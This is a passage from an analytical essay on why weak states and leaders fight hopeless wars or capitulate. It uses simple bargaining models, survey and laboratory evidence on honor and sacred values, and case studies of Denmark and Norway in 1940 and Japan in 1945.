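The demand that Saddam leave Iraq also gave him a chance to escape. He refused, and American soldiers captured him that December. An Iraqi court later sentenced him to death, so in hindsight almost any retirement would have been better for him.

But a leader in this position has to decide whether to believe the offer of a safe retirement. In the earlier example, a safe retirement was worth 0.2 and fighting 0.1. If his hosts might hand him over for trial and leave him with nothing, he should accept only if he thinks the chance that they will protect him is above 50 percent. Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, resigned in August 2003 and went into exile in Nigeria. Less than three years later Nigeria agreed to give him up, and an international court eventually sentenced him to fifty years in prison. Any dictator considering exile since then could take Taylor's case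 into account. The offer of exile therefore has its own commitment problem, because the leader can't enforce the promise once he has given up his army.

In late 2025, the United States had gathered a large naval force in the Caribbean and wanted Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, out. Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Maduro told President Donald Trump by phone in November that he was willing to leave if he and his family received a full legal amnesty. Trump refused most of his requests and gave him a week to go. Maduro stayed, and on January 3, 2026, American forces seized him in Caracas and flew him to New York to face drug charges.

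If the report is right, Maduro was bargaining over the value and safety of his own retirement, not holding out for Venezuela's independence or a military victory, and what he could get was not enough for him. He may also have thought that Trump was bluffing. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over as acting president, so most of the regime survived his removal. His colleagues had much less to lose from his departure than he did. A threat to the leader can call for a different response than a threat to the regime.

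Generous exits can also weaken the deterrent against reckless wars. If every leader who lost a war could count on a pleasant retirement, the punishment that the public uses to discourage such wars in Downs and Rocke's model would lose much of its force. A country trying to end one war may reasonably accept that, but generous exits are less attractive as a general policy.

### The people who do the fighting

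The gamble requires some chance of a result that would save the leader, even if that result falls short of winning the war. When there is no such chance, the only argument left for fighting on is that each month of war may be another month in office. A leader could prolong a war for that reason alone, though he would be delaying his removal rather than gambling.

A leader's motives also don't explain why other people go along with him. In the example, he gains a one-in-ten chance of keeping his job while the country loses 34 of its 40 points. Soldiers and civilians suffer most of that loss and have no stake in his career. Some fight because the state will punish them if they don't, and others because they know less than the leader about how badly the war is going. They may also want what he wants. Significant parts of the German working class supported annexations and a war indemnity, and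 one association of workers' organizations asked for a peace that guaranteed compensation for the people's sacrifices. To that extent, the rulers were gambling for something that some of their people also wanted.

Followers who stop believing in the gamble can end it. In late October 1918, when Germany was already asking for an armistice, its admirals ordered the fleet out for a last battle against the British, largely to save the navy's honor. The sailors refused. Their mutiny spread to the port of Kiel and then across the country, and within two weeks the Kaiser had lost his throne.

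## Honor, sacred values and the refusal of unfair terms

The German admirals who ordered the fleet to sea in October 1918 knew it could not win the war. Adolf von Trotha, the fleet's chief of staff, had argued that an honorable last battle would give rise to a new German navy, even if the old one was sunk. Many officers also felt it would be shameful to hand over ships that had spent most of the war in port. People call both motives honor, but only the first depended on Germany having a navy again. The shame of handing over the ships could also explain fighting with no hope of later gain.

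### Honor as a reputation and honor for its own sake

One kind of honor is a reputation that deters later challengers, as in Sechser's model. Dafoe (2012), in *Resolve, Reputation, and War*, notes that honor tends to matter most where property is easy to steal and the authorities are weak, as among herders. States also have no higher authority to protect them, and their opponents consider how they behaved in the past. War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth?* gives the example of Argentina's foreign minister, who discussed the 1982 Falklands War as part of a long history going back to the Suez crisis, in which Britain had backed down.

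Suppose a reputation for resolve would be worth R to a state in its later disputes. The state can earn it only by fighting, and has a chance σ of still existing afterward. Fighting is then worth

p − c + σR.

In the hopeless war used earlier (p = 0.05, c = 0.20), a state that faces a demand for everything should fight if σR is above 0.15. If R is 0.3, the state should fight only if it has a better than even chance of surviving the war. If it can survive only by winning, σ is 0.05, and its reputation would have to be worth more than three times everything in dispute.

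People may also value refusing to submit for its own sake, as the Melians said they did. They then suffer a loss s if they concede, whatever happens later, so only this kind of honor can explain a fight when nobody expects another contest. It includes the wish to be remembered as brave, which doesn't depend on future disputes either.

If any concession made under threat counts as submission, the weaker side will give up at most 1 − s − (p − c). The stronger side wants at least 1 − p − c′, where c′ is its own cost of fighting. A settlement therefore exists only if

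s ≤ c + c′.

If each side would lose 0.20 by fighting, an s above 0.40 rules out every settlement, whatever the odds of victory. With a smaller s, the stronger side can still avoid war by asking for less.

The two kinds of honor are hard to tell apart in practice, partly because people can keep a habit after it stops being useful. Dafoe cites the modern American South, where people defend their honor long after the conditions that made this necessary have faded.

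### Sacred values and anger

A sacred value is something people refuse to trade for any amount of material gain. It concerns a particular thing, such as a holy site or a homeland, while honor concerns the act of submitting, so a people might pay a humiliating tribute and still refuse to give up a shrine.

When defeat is almost certain, whether people fight for a shrine can depend on whether they object to losing it or to handing it over. If they can't bear to lose it, they will fight for any chance of keeping it, but they have no reason to fight if there is no chance, because the enemy will take it either way. People who can't bear to hand it over themselves may fight even when they have no chance of keeping it.

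Anger at unfair terms depends on how much the stronger side demands. Suppose anger lowers the weaker side's payoff from conceding by 0.4 × d, where d is the share demanded. Conceding everything then gives the weaker side −0.40, which is worse than the −0.15 it expects from war, so it fights. But it would accept a demand for 82 percent, and the stronger side prefers any settlement that gives it more than 75 percent to war. At this strength, anger leads to war only if the stronger side fails to anticipate it or refuses to demand less.

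| Motive | Value of conceding | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Honor as reputation | 1 − d − σR | No later contest to prepare for |
| Honor for its own sake | 1 − d − s | Terms that do not feel like submission |
| Sacred value | Unacceptable at any price | Terms that leave the sacred thing alone |
| Anger at unfairness | 1 − d − 0.4d | A smaller demand |

Anger can also make people want to punish the enemy. *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?*, a study of young Israeli Jews, found that support for violence had more to do with meaning and justice than with what the violence would achieve. It warns that people who feel their existence is at stake may support violence even when it is unlikely to succeed.

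### What Ukrainians would accept

The best evidence on how people weigh submission against lives comes from Ukraine. In July 2022, Dill, Howlett and Muller-Crepon asked 1,160 Ukrainians to choose between strategies for the war (*At any cost*, 2024). They used a conjoint experiment, which builds each option from randomly chosen features to estimate how much each feature matters.

Under a given strategy, Ukraine might keep all its territory, recognize Crimea as Russian, or recognize Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk as Russian. It might end up fully independent, neutral without NATO or EU membership, or under a Russian-controlled government in Kyiv. Over the next three months, about 6,000, 12,000 or 24,000 civilians would die, along with a similar number of soldiers, and the risk of a Russian nuclear strike would be 0, 5 or 15 percent.

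Respondents were 36 percentage points less likely to choose a strategy if it ended in a Russian-controlled government instead of full independence, and 20 points less likely if it ceded all three regions. Deaths and nuclear risk mattered much less, except when the two strategies had the same political and territorial outcome. Dill and colleagues conclude that Ukrainians rejected concessions regardless of the consequences.

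When only one of the two strategies led to a Russian-controlled government, respondents chose the other 79 percent of the time. This is a strong preference, since choosing at random would give 50 percent. But respondents still chose the strategy that led to Russian control about one time in five, so "categorical" describes the overall pattern better than it describes every Ukrainian.

The experiment also gave each strategy a likely outcome, so respondents were deciding how many deaths they would accept for a result they could expect, not whether to fight without hope. Someone who chooses independence at 24,000 civilian deaths over Russian control at 6,000, with all else equal, values independence at 18,000 lives or more. To accept the same extra deaths for a one in twenty chance of independence, that person would have to value it at 360,000 lives or more. The lower odds make no difference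 to someone who would refuse Russian control however many people died, but the experiment can't distinguish that person from someone who would accept it only to prevent a very large number of deaths.

The survey also cannot separate honor from fear as motives. Russian occupation had already brought killings and deportations, so a respondent who cared only about saving lives might also have rejected a Russian-controlled government.

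### Whether refusal weakens as a war goes on

In *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?*, Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon (2026) repeated the experiment with 2,580 people in unoccupied Ukraine between December 2024 and January 2025. Half saw the original figures for deaths and nuclear risk, while the other half saw figures for a full year of war, with up to 160,000 soldiers killed and up to a 45 percent risk of a nuclear strike.

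| | July 2022 | Winter 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a Russian-controlled government on support | −36 points | −31 points |
| Effect of ceding Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk | −20 points | −12 points |
| Avoided a Russian-controlled government when they could | 79% | 76–77% |
| Then chose full territorial integrity | 72% | 65% |

Opposition to losing territory had clearly softened, but opposition to a Russian-controlled government had barely changed. Half the sample was shown much higher costs, which made little difference. High nuclear risk, for example, reduced support by only about 4 points more when it was 45 percent than at 15 percent.

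Polls using simpler questions also found that Ukrainians were more flexible on some demands than on others. In a 2022 survey published by the University of Colorado Boulder, 14.9 percent wanted an immediate, conditional ceasefire and intensive negotiations. In a June 2024 poll reported by the Belfer Center, more than 82 percent rejected Russia's demand that Ukraine withdraw from four regions and recognize them as Russian, but only about 59 percent rejected neutral, non-nuclear status.

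The evidence that war weariness caused the softening is mixed. Dill and colleagues found that people who had suffered more from the war were more willing to make concessions, but no more sensitive to the expected deaths. Attitudes also did not change more in places more exposed to the war. Ukrainians may instead have become less hopeful. The share who believed Ukraine would win fell from 97 percent at the start of the invasion to 88 percent in late 2024, though the great majority still did not think the war hopeless.

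The interviews ended a month before President Trump announced that he was pursuing a deal to end the war. They therefore show that people can categorically refuse foreign rule for almost three years, but not whether they keep refusing when an ally presses for concessions.

### When better offers make things worse

If people are only holding out for a better deal, a large enough payment should persuade them. In 2007 the psychologist Jeremy Ginges, the anthropologist Scott Atran and their colleagues tested this in *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict*. They presented hypothetical peace deals to more than 1,800 Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. Each deal required compromise over something many participants held sacred, such as the land of Israel or the refugees' right of return.

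Some participants saw only the compromise. Others saw it with an added material benefit, such as money. A third group saw it with a symbolic concession, in which the other side would give up something sacred of its own. Among people who held the issue sacred, the material benefit increased anger and support for violence, though it made the deal objectively better, while the symbolic concession reduced both.

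In the calculation, a payment m should raise the value of conceding to 1 − d − s + m. But if people take the payment as an insult, s also rises, and if it rises by more than m, the offer makes refusal more likely. A symbolic concession lowers s directly, because an enemy that gives up something precious is no longer treating the other side as a people it can buy.

These were reactions to imaginary deals, and other work suggests more room for compromise. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* asked representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians about 256 possible deals. Both groups preferred 55 of them to the status quo. The most popular of these combined practical benefits, such as freedom of movement and prisoner releases, with access to holy sites and recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. People may accept practical benefits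 more readily as part of such a deal than in exchange for giving up something sacred.

An appeal to another value can also work where money does not. *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts* found that a concrete future threat to democracy could change non-religious Israelis' attitudes to the conflict. They only had to consider what else they might lose by keeping the land, without putting a price on it.

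Atran (2025) argues in *What Sustains Wars* that sacred values help decide wars. He describes "devoted actors", whose identity has merged with their group's and who will not bargain over its ideals. One of his examples is Britain in late May 1940. The War Cabinet decided not to negotiate, even though the government expected to evacuate at most 50,000 troops from Dunkirk and Hitler was willing to offer Britain milder terms than France. Churchill told officials that Britain's story should end only when "each of us lies choking in his own blood upon the ground".

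Britain is a doubtful example of a state fighting a hopeless war, though. It had the Channel, a strong navy and air force, and some prospect of American help, and its leaders had good reason to doubt Hitler's promises. Atran accepts that Britain had some hope, but thinks its will to resist came from a deeper attachment to liberal values. He also cites the Soviet Union in 1941, but by his own account Hitler promised the Soviets only enslavement or annihilation, which people would refuse even without sacred values.

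### Presidents from a culture of honor

To test whether honor affects decisions about force, researchers need leaders who care about it to different degrees but face otherwise similar choices. *Honor and War* (Dafoe and Caughey, 2016) compares US presidents raised in the South with the rest. Earlier experiments by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett found that Southerners reacted more angrily to insults than other Americans and were more likely to think an insult made them look weak.

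An earlier version of the study, in Dafoe's dissertation, covers 192 disputes from 1816 to 2001, each between the United States and one other country and involving at least a threat or show of force. Of these, 64 began under the eleven Southern presidents. The published version extends the data to 2010 and, according to ScienceBlog's *U.S. presidents from the South more likely to use force*, includes 215 such disputes. Under Southern presidents, the United States was twice as likely to use force and three times as likely to win, and disputes lasted twice as long on average.

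Eleven presidents is a small group, so Dafoe and Caughey shuffled the label "Southern" at random among all the presidents to see how often chance would produce such a pattern. It did so 3 percent of the time in the dissertation's main comparison. They then tried 96 variants, such as matching each Southerner with a president who took office in similar conditions. The median across these variants was 6.7 percent, so the result is suggestive but not secure.

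They also considered other differences between the regions. Racism might have led Southern presidents to underestimate non-white opponents, but non-Southerners had a slightly larger share of their disputes with such opponents. If Southerners had a taste for fighting, they should have entered more disputes, but both groups entered about 1.6 a year. Southern presidents differed only in how they behaved once a dispute had begun, as one would expect if they especially disliked backing down.

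The study provides little evidence about hopeless wars, because the United States lost only four of the 192 disputes and its survival was rarely at stake. Toughness may well have helped a powerful country with many disputes still to come.

### Refusing money in the laboratory

People also reject unfair terms when nothing sacred is at stake. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer. In typical experiments, proposers offer 40 to 50 percent, and responders reject offers below 20 percent about half the time.

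Hoffman, McCabe and Smith (1996) note in *On expectations and the monetary stakes in ultimatum games* that the sum to be divided in these games is typically no more than $10. They compared games played for $10 and $100 and found no significant difference in offers or rejections. For years, researchers generally believed that the stakes hardly mattered.

Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, suspected that earlier experiments had used too little money and produced too few low offers to show whether stakes affect rejections. They ran the game in eight villages in Meghalaya, in northeast India, with much larger stakes and a design that encouraged low offers. As the stakes rose, responders became less likely to reject an offer of the same percentage, and rejection rates approached zero.

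This makes sense if anger grows more slowly than the sum at stake. Suppose a responder would pay up to $3 to punish someone who offers 20 percent. She would reject $2 out of $10 but accept $20 out of $100. Applied to war, this would suggest that anger at unfair terms matters less when refusing them means losing a city or an army.

But refusals in the laboratory are weak evidence about whether a country would surrender, whatever the results show. In the ultimatum game, a responder can punish the proposer while giving up little herself. If she rejects $2 out of $10, the proposer loses $8, four times what she gives up. In the hopeless war used earlier, the weaker side loses 0.15 by refusing a demand for everything, and the stronger side loses 0.25, less than twice as much. The stronger side also still gets what it wanted 95 percent of the time.

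Other differences make refusal more likely in war than in the game. The players divide money that neither owned before, whereas the target of a threat already owns what the enemy demands. The game's stakes are cash, which people routinely trade, and accepting a low offer does not put the responder under the proposer's rule. The responder also decides alone and loses their own money by refusing, whereas when a government refuses, the harm can fall on its soldiers. So neither the Meghalaya result nor the rejection of a $2 offer shows whether a people would fight or accept conquest.

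### Whether honor is only a pretext

Leaders have good reasons to talk about honor even when they have other motives. A president who fears losing office can hardly ask soldiers to die for his career, so he may appeal to their country's honor instead. In Atran's reading, Thucydides saw courage and honor largely as tools for mobilizing men in pursuit of a city's power.

Leaders who talk about honor can also mean deterrence. Dafoe quotes President Lyndon Johnson's warning that if America's commitment is dishonored in South Vietnam, "it is dishonored in forty other alliances or more". Johnson was worried about what allies and enemies would do next. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow attributes 73 of 94 wars mainly to standing or revenge, but his count relies on his own judgment of why leaders acted, so it doesn't settle whether they fought for honor itself.

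The sceptic's argument is strongest against public speeches. Dafoe points out that policymakers also appeal to honor in private, where they have less reason to pretend. The Ukrainians who rejected a Russian-controlled government had no office to protect, and they entered their answers on a tablet without an interviewer's involvement. They may have been repeating what their leaders had told them, since those who trusted the president most were also the most opposed to concessions. But if they had come to believe what they were told, it was their own motive too.

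Behavior is better evidence than words. One test is whether leaders become less stubborn as they get closer to leaving office. A reputation is more useful to a new leader, who has years to use it, than to one about to leave. But leaders who value honor for itself should value it just as much at the end. Dafoe compared the same leaders at different points in their time in office and found that they were more likely to use force in a dispute early on, and that their early disputes were longer and deadlier. This suggests that much of what looks like honor is concern for reputation, though honor valued for itself could explain whatever stubbornness remains at the end.

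Another test would be to offer secret terms. A leader who cares about reputation should be willing to concede more if nobody will find out, but one who finds submission itself shameful should not. Offering a large private payment would help identify a leader who is using sacred values as a bargaining tactic, because he should accept it, while a true believer should be insulted.

However, people can surrender and still have meant what they said about honor. Atran includes the last defenders of the Azovstal steel plant in Mariupol among his examples of the will to fight. In May 2022, after nearly three months of siege, more than two thousand of them surrendered when their commanders ordered them to save their lives. Few Ukrainians thought they had disgraced themselves. If yielding after a hard fight is less shameful than yielding without one, s falls as the fighting goes on, and honor may require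 people to resist, but not to the end.

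## Why some states give in: Denmark in 1940

Danish soldiers fought the German army for about four hours on April 9, 1940. Within two hours, their government had decided to surrender, before much of the army had seen the enemy. If weak states fight because of hope, distrust, honor or danger to their leaders, all four should have been weak in a state that gave in this quickly. This is mostly true of Denmark, but its leaders had plenty of reasons to distrust Germany.

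### The morning of April 9

German troops crossed the Danish border at 4:15. Five minutes later the German minister in Copenhagen, Cecil von Renthe-Fink, called on Foreign Minister Peter Munch at home. According to the Danish government's account, which prosecutors used at Nuremberg (trial transcript, PHDN, 1945), Renthe-Fink said Germany had proof that Britain was about to occupy bases in Denmark and Norway, so German troops had come to protect Denmark. He said bombers would soon be over Copenhagen, with orders not to bomb until further notice. He added that Germany would guarantee Denmark's territory and independence and stay out of its internal government, but the Danes had to prevent any resistance. The written note, which The History Man at Large (2020) reproduces, warned of "needless bloodshed".

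Munch replied that the story of a British plan was baseless. He protested against the violation of Danish neutrality and said he would have to take the demands to the king and the prime minister.

About 800 German soldiers had meanwhile landed in Copenhagen harbor and marched to the Citadel, where they blew open the locked door and captured the garrison. The surprise was complete, according to *Report to Lord Halifax on the German occupation of Denmark* by Smith (1940), the British minister in Copenhagen. That morning the War Ministry's chief official drove past a German sentry he took for a Dane, and realized his mistake only when a bullet went through the lapels of his coat.

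King Christian X met his ministers and commanders at Amalienborg Palace while his guards exchanged fire with German soldiers in the streets nearby. General William Prior, who commanded the army, wanted to keep fighting, but the others favored surrender. At six o'clock the government ordered a ceasefire. The order took two hours to reach some units. One colonel thought the Germans had forced it on the government and took his men to Sweden.

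Germany sent two infantry divisions, a motorized brigade and more than 500 aircraft. Denmark's army had 15,450 men, according to Warfare History Network's *German Invasion of Denmark*, and just over half were conscripts with two months' service. Before the invasion, the government had kept the army out of defensive positions to avoid provoking Germany. One count puts Danish military deaths at 16 and another at 26. Historians disagree about German deaths, but there were probably only two or three.

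### No hope of rescue

Danish leaders already knew not to expect help. In 1937 Prime Minister Thorvald Stauning raised the German threat with the British foreign secretary, who offered only diplomatic support. In February 1940 Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, confirmed that Britain could not help a country so close to Germany. Holbraad (2017) recounts in *Danish Reactions to German Occupation* that Norway and Sweden had also turned down a joint defense, mainly because they thought Denmark's position was hopeless. Denmark therefore had less reason to hope for rescue than the Melians, who could at least imagine Sparta sending a fleet.

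The army also could not hold out alone in a small, flat country bordering Germany. But its weakness was partly deliberate. Parliament had cut the army from 52 battalions to 35 in 1922 and to 24 in 1932. Stauning's Social Democrats and Munch's Radical Liberals believed that a larger force could not stop Germany and might provoke it. The Conservatives answered that Germany would probably attack while most of its forces were busy elsewhere, so a reasonable defense might deter it.

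Although Germany was busy facing Britain and France in the west in April 1940, a stronger Danish army might still not have deterred Hitler, who wanted Danish airfields for his attack on Norway. But a government that expects to surrender has little reason to prepare for war, and poor preparation makes surrender more sensible.

### Surrender without trust

The Danes had at least as much reason to distrust Hitler as the Finns had to distrust Stalin. Munch knew that the reason Renthe-Fink gave for the invasion was false, and Germany was breaking a non-aggression pact it had signed with Denmark less than a year before. Hitler had also broken his word over Czechoslovakia.

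But refusing could not protect Denmark as it might have protected Finland. The Finns still held fortifications that the Soviet Union wanted them to give up. The Germans were already in Copenhagen and would soon have the rest of Denmark, whatever its government said.

In the Finnish example, fighting was never worthwhile if defeat was as bad as surrendering and then being betrayed. Denmark was in that position. Surrender was better even if Germany's promise was worthless, because it avoided the harm of the fighting, c.

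If submitting also brings a loss of honor, s, and Denmark has no chance of winning, it should fight only if

s > c + (1 − q)(1 − d + M),

where q is the chance of betrayal, d is the share of the stakes that Germany demands, and M is the further loss from either defeat or betrayal. With some of the Finnish figures (c = 0.1, d = 0.4, M = 0.5) and an 80 percent chance of betrayal, s has to be above 0.32. Denmark's leaders would have to mind submission about a third as much as losing everything in dispute.

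### Offices and honor

Denmark's leaders lost little by surrendering. The king kept his throne, and Stauning remained prime minister until he died in May 1942. The Liberals and Conservatives joined his government instead of trying to bring it down. Munch lost his post in July 1940 because the Conservatives wanted him out, but many defeated leaders suffer far worse. None of them could have been sure on April 9 that they would fare this well, but the German terms did not require anyone to resign.

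The role of honor is harder to judge. Denmark fought briefly and protested before it gave in, and Bryld's history textbook *Danmark* calls the resistance symbolic. But there is little sign that the government planned a short fight to satisfy honor. Danish troops had standing orders to oppose violations of neutrality, and the border units were following them. Those that fought on after six o'clock had not heard about the ceasefire.

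The German terms also made surrender look less like submission. Because Germany described the occupation as protection, the Danish government could claim that it had not joined the war on either side. But the royal guards were so angry at the order to disarm that some tried to take back their weapons. According to Holbraad, frustration at Denmark's feeble response to the invasion was one reason some Danish officers later volunteered to fight for Germany on the Eastern Front.

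Danish attitudes to war may also have mattered. In his New Year speech for 1940, Stauning said that the people's aversion to war and the character of the country made it impossible to prepare effectively for a real one. Denmark had fought Prussia and Austria in 1864 and lost Schleswig and Holstein, and the defeat strengthened the Danes' wish to stay out of European power politics.

### Why Norway fought

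Germany's minister in Oslo delivered a similar note at about the same hour. The *German Ultimatum (Memorandum) to the Norwegian and Danish Governments* (1940) promised to respect Norway's territory and independence and threatened to break any resistance "by all possible means". The Norwegian cabinet rejected it within about an hour.

Norway had several advantages over Denmark. It was long and mountainous, and its allies could reach it by sea, with British and French troops landing within about a week. Its leaders also had time to escape, because a fortress in the Oslofjord sank the cruiser *Blücher*, which was carrying staff meant to take control of the capital. King Haakon VII, the cabinet and the parliament left Oslo by train that morning, when German soldiers were already in the streets around the Danish king's palace.

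These advantages made a longer war possible, but Norway still had to decide whether to fight one. United Press Association's *Decision to Fight Was in the Balance*, a newspaper report from the following week, says the government asked parliament for authority to negotiate an agreement with Germany. Parliament had already appointed three negotiators when news came that a handful of Norwegian soldiers had driven back Germans pursuing the king. Vidkun Quisling, the leader of a small fascist party, had also proclaimed himself prime minister with German support. According to the report, these two events settled the decision in favor of fighting.

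On April 10 the German minister met Haakon and demanded that he appoint Quisling. Haakon refused to negotiate on those terms, according to WW2 Days' *Hitler Orders Conquest of Neutral Denmark, Norway*, and told his cabinet he would abdicate if it wanted to accept them.

Quisling helps explain why the talks failed, though not Norway's first refusal, which came before he proclaimed his government that evening. The German terms became much worse after he appeared, while Norway's mountains and the prospect of British help stayed the same. Accepting the new terms would have removed the cabinet and put the country under a man whose party had never won a seat in parliament. The attempt to capture the king also gave Norwegians a new reason to doubt that Germany wanted an honest settlement.

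Germany did not demand that Denmark make its Nazi party leader prime minister. His party had won only 1.8 percent of the vote in 1939. If Renthe-Fink, the German envoy, had insisted on appointing him, the Danish cabinet would have had much less reason to stop the fighting, but it would still have had no mountains to retreat to.

### How the bargain held up

At first, Germany kept much of its promise, largely because Danish cooperation was useful. With a Danish government running the country, Germany needed fewer officials and soldiers there, and it could buy Danish food. Holbraad cites research by the historian Mogens Nissen, who found that Denmark supplied 4 to 5 percent of Germany's meat at first and 10 to 12 percent later. Nissen concluded that these exports helped keep the occupation lenient.

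Denmark kept its parliament, courts, police and even a small army. It held a parliamentary election in March 1943, with the Communists banned. Almost 90 percent of eligible voters took part, and 95 percent of the votes went to parties in the governing coalition.

The promise not to interfere in internal government wore away much sooner:

| Date | German demand | Danish response |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1940 | A customs and monetary union | Negotiated, then let the talks end |
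| Summer 1941 | Arrest of leading Communists and a new minister of justice | Complied, and banned the party |
| November 1941 | Membership of the Anti-Comintern Pact, an alliance against communism | Joined with reservations |
| November 1942 | A new government that included Nazi sympathizers | Changed the prime minister but kept the sympathizers out |
| August 1943 | A state of emergency and the death penalty for sabotage | Refused |

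This looks like the salami tactics in Fearon's model, though Denmark was giving up control over its politics instead of territory. Until 1943 each demand was easier to accept than the likely alternatives, direct German rule or a Nazi government. A Nazi government was a real danger, since Hitler said early in 1942 that he eventually wanted the Danish Nazi leader, Frits Clausen, to replace the king. Erik Scavenius, who succeeded Munch as foreign minister, expected Germany to win the war and thought Denmark would have to find a place in a German-led Europe.

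By the summer of 1943 Germany had suffered major defeats in Russia and Africa, and Danes had less reason to expect a German victory. Strikes and sabotage spread, and crowds fought German soldiers in several towns. On August 28 Germany demanded that the Danish government ban strikes and any gathering of more than five people, impose a curfew, and introduce the death penalty for sabotage. The cabinet and party leaders agreed at once to refuse. They replied that the measures would destroy any chance of lasting public order.

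That night German troops attacked Danish barracks and naval bases, killing about two dozen Danes. The navy sank most of its ships to keep the Germans from taking them, and a few others escaped to Sweden. The German commander declared a state of emergency the next day and took executive power. The ministers met for the last time and offered the king their resignations. Senior civil servants kept running the country without them.

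Denmark was no stronger in August 1943, when it refused Germany's demands, than in April 1940, when it gave in, so its own military odds cannot explain the change. But by 1943 it could expect others to defeat Germany. The demands were also worse, since accepting them would have made the government responsible for the execution of Danes who resisted. And refusing did not commit the country to war. The ministers gave up their offices, which leaders who cared only about keeping power would not have done.

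### What surrender saved and cost

Norway fought for two months. Well over a thousand Norwegian soldiers and civilians died, and German aircraft bombed several towns. The Allies withdrew their troops in June, and the king and cabinet sailed to Britain, leaving the country to a German commissioner and later to Quisling. Fighting did not spare Norway from occupation, since Germany held both Norway and Denmark until May 1945. But Norway's legal government escaped to join the Allies, while Denmark's spent three years cooperating with Germany.

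The difference was especially important for Jews. In Norway, German and Norwegian police deported more than 700 in 1942 and 1943, and only a few dozen of them survived. Germany did not try to round up the Danish Jews until October 1943, weeks after the Danish government had ceased to function. A German diplomat leaked the plan, and more than 7,000 people escaped by boat to Sweden. The Germans caught fewer than 500, most of whom survived. The escape depended on the warning, the boats and Sweden's willingness to take people in, but Denmark's earlier cooperation seems to have helped delay the danger until Jews had a better chance of getting away.

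Denmark's surrender also harmed other people. Aircraft made more than 200 landings and takeoffs at Aalborg airfield on the first day, mostly to carry troops and fuel to Norway. Danish farms helped feed Germany throughout the war, and Danish police interned Communists at Germany's demand. Counting only Danish gains and losses makes the surrender look better than it was.

### The argument since 1945

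Danes have argued ever since about the surrender and the cooperation that followed. In December 1944 the Freedom Council, which led the resistance, told the political parties that Denmark must rearm and give up isolated neutrality after the war. Parliament set up an inquiry into the events of April 9. The inquiry's evidence, published by Folketinget (1946), includes an interrogation of Renthe-Fink and Munch's comments on it.

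The first postwar historians mostly identified with the resistance. Later ones were more sympathetic to the government, and Holbraad finds that most now tend to justify limited cooperation. Bo Lidegaard, for example, treats the government and the resistance as parts of one struggle to protect Danish democracy. Henning Poulsen suggests that many Danes supported both, finding resistance desirable and cooperation comforting.

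As late as 2003, Prime Minister Anders Fogh Rasmussen condemned the policy of cooperation on moral grounds, arguing that Hitler would have won if everyone had behaved as Denmark's leaders did. He had a point, since Denmark regained its freedom only because other countries fought. But his argument is stronger against the three years of cooperation that followed than against the decision to surrender on April 9. A few more hours of fighting in Copenhagen would probably have killed many people without doing much to slow the invasion of Norway.

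### When a weak state is likely to give in

The Danish case suggests that a weak state is more likely to capitulate when refusing cannot keep the enemy out and nobody is coming to help. Capitulation is more likely still if the terms leave the government and most of daily life in place. It is also more likely if the enemy needs the weaker side's cooperation, because even a dishonest enemy then has a reason to keep its word, though only while that cooperation is useful.

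Denmark met all these conditions, so we cannot tell from its case alone which were necessary. Other cases suggest that mild terms were not necessary. In March 1939 Czechoslovakia's president, Emil Hácha, signed away his country's independence after the Germans threatened to bomb Prague. The three Baltic states let in Soviet garrisons while their armies were intact and before any invasion had begun.

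Flat land and a powerful neighbor are not enough to make a state give in. The Netherlands was also small, flat and next to Germany, but it fought for five days in May 1940 and surrendered only after German bombers had destroyed the center of Rotterdam. Unlike Denmark, the Netherlands could expect British and French help.

The speed of the attack may have mattered as much as any of this. Denmark's leaders had less than two hours to decide, with bombers overhead and German soldiers near the palace. With weeks to consider the terms, as the Finnish cabinet had, they might have mobilized the army or moved the government abroad.

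## Japan in 1945: several motives at once

Unlike Denmark's leaders, Japan's had months to decide whether to surrender. By June 1945 they knew they could not win, but they fought on until mid-August, when they surrendered with at least four million men still under arms and before any American troops had landed on the main home islands. Neither honor nor the odds of victory can explain both decisions alone, because honor should have kept Japan fighting in August and the odds should have led it to surrender much sooner.

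Germany had surrendered in May, and American forces finished capturing Okinawa in June. American bombers had burned most of Japan's large cities, and a blockade had stopped nearly all food imports. On June 9 the army's chief of staff, Umezu Yoshijiro, told Emperor Hirohito that the troops in Manchuria had enough ammunition for only one battle. The emperor reasoned that the forces at home, which had worse equipment, could not fight at all. Three days later an admiral reported that the suicide boats meant to defend the coast ran on used car engines. According to Shoji's *Japanese Termination of the Pacific War*, Hirohito told Foreign Minister Togo Shigenori on June 20 to end the war as quickly as possible.

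### A battle for better terms

The army accepted that it could not win the war, but it planned to inflict such heavy losses on an American landing that the United States would offer a negotiated peace. This plan was called Ketsu Go. Frank, in *Ending the Asia-Pacific War*, explains that Japanese commanders thought American morale was brittle despite the country's enormous material power. They also worked out that the landing would come in southern Kyushu, which was within range of American fighters based on Okinawa, and they packed Kyushu with troops.

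The Americans planned to land fourteen divisions on Kyushu on November 1 and expected to face about six Japanese divisions. By August, Japan had fourteen divisions and eleven brigades on the island. It also had about 10,700 aircraft ready, many for suicide attacks. American codebreakers followed the buildup, and General Douglas MacArthur's intelligence chief warned that the two sides might soon be equal in strength, which was "not the recipe for victory".

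Japan's threat to inflict heavy losses on an invasion force was real, and it worried American leaders. About 35 percent of the American force on Okinawa had been killed or injured, and Admiral William Leahy, President Harry Truman's chief of staff, wanted to ease the surrender terms to avoid similar losses. Shoji, following Kecskemeti, treats this fear as leverage that Japan could use to win concessions.

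But the Americans could starve Japan instead of landing or offering better terms, and Ketsu Go, a plan to fight a landing, offered no defense against this. The navy had always considered an invasion foolish, and Admiral Chester Nimitz, its senior commander in the Pacific, had privately withdrawn his support for one in May. About half of Japan's population lived in areas that depended on food from elsewhere, and by August only a modest rail network could still move it in bulk. On August 11 the American air command made railways a higher-priority target than cities. Frank believes this would soon have put millions of people at risk of starvation.

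### Waiting for Moscow

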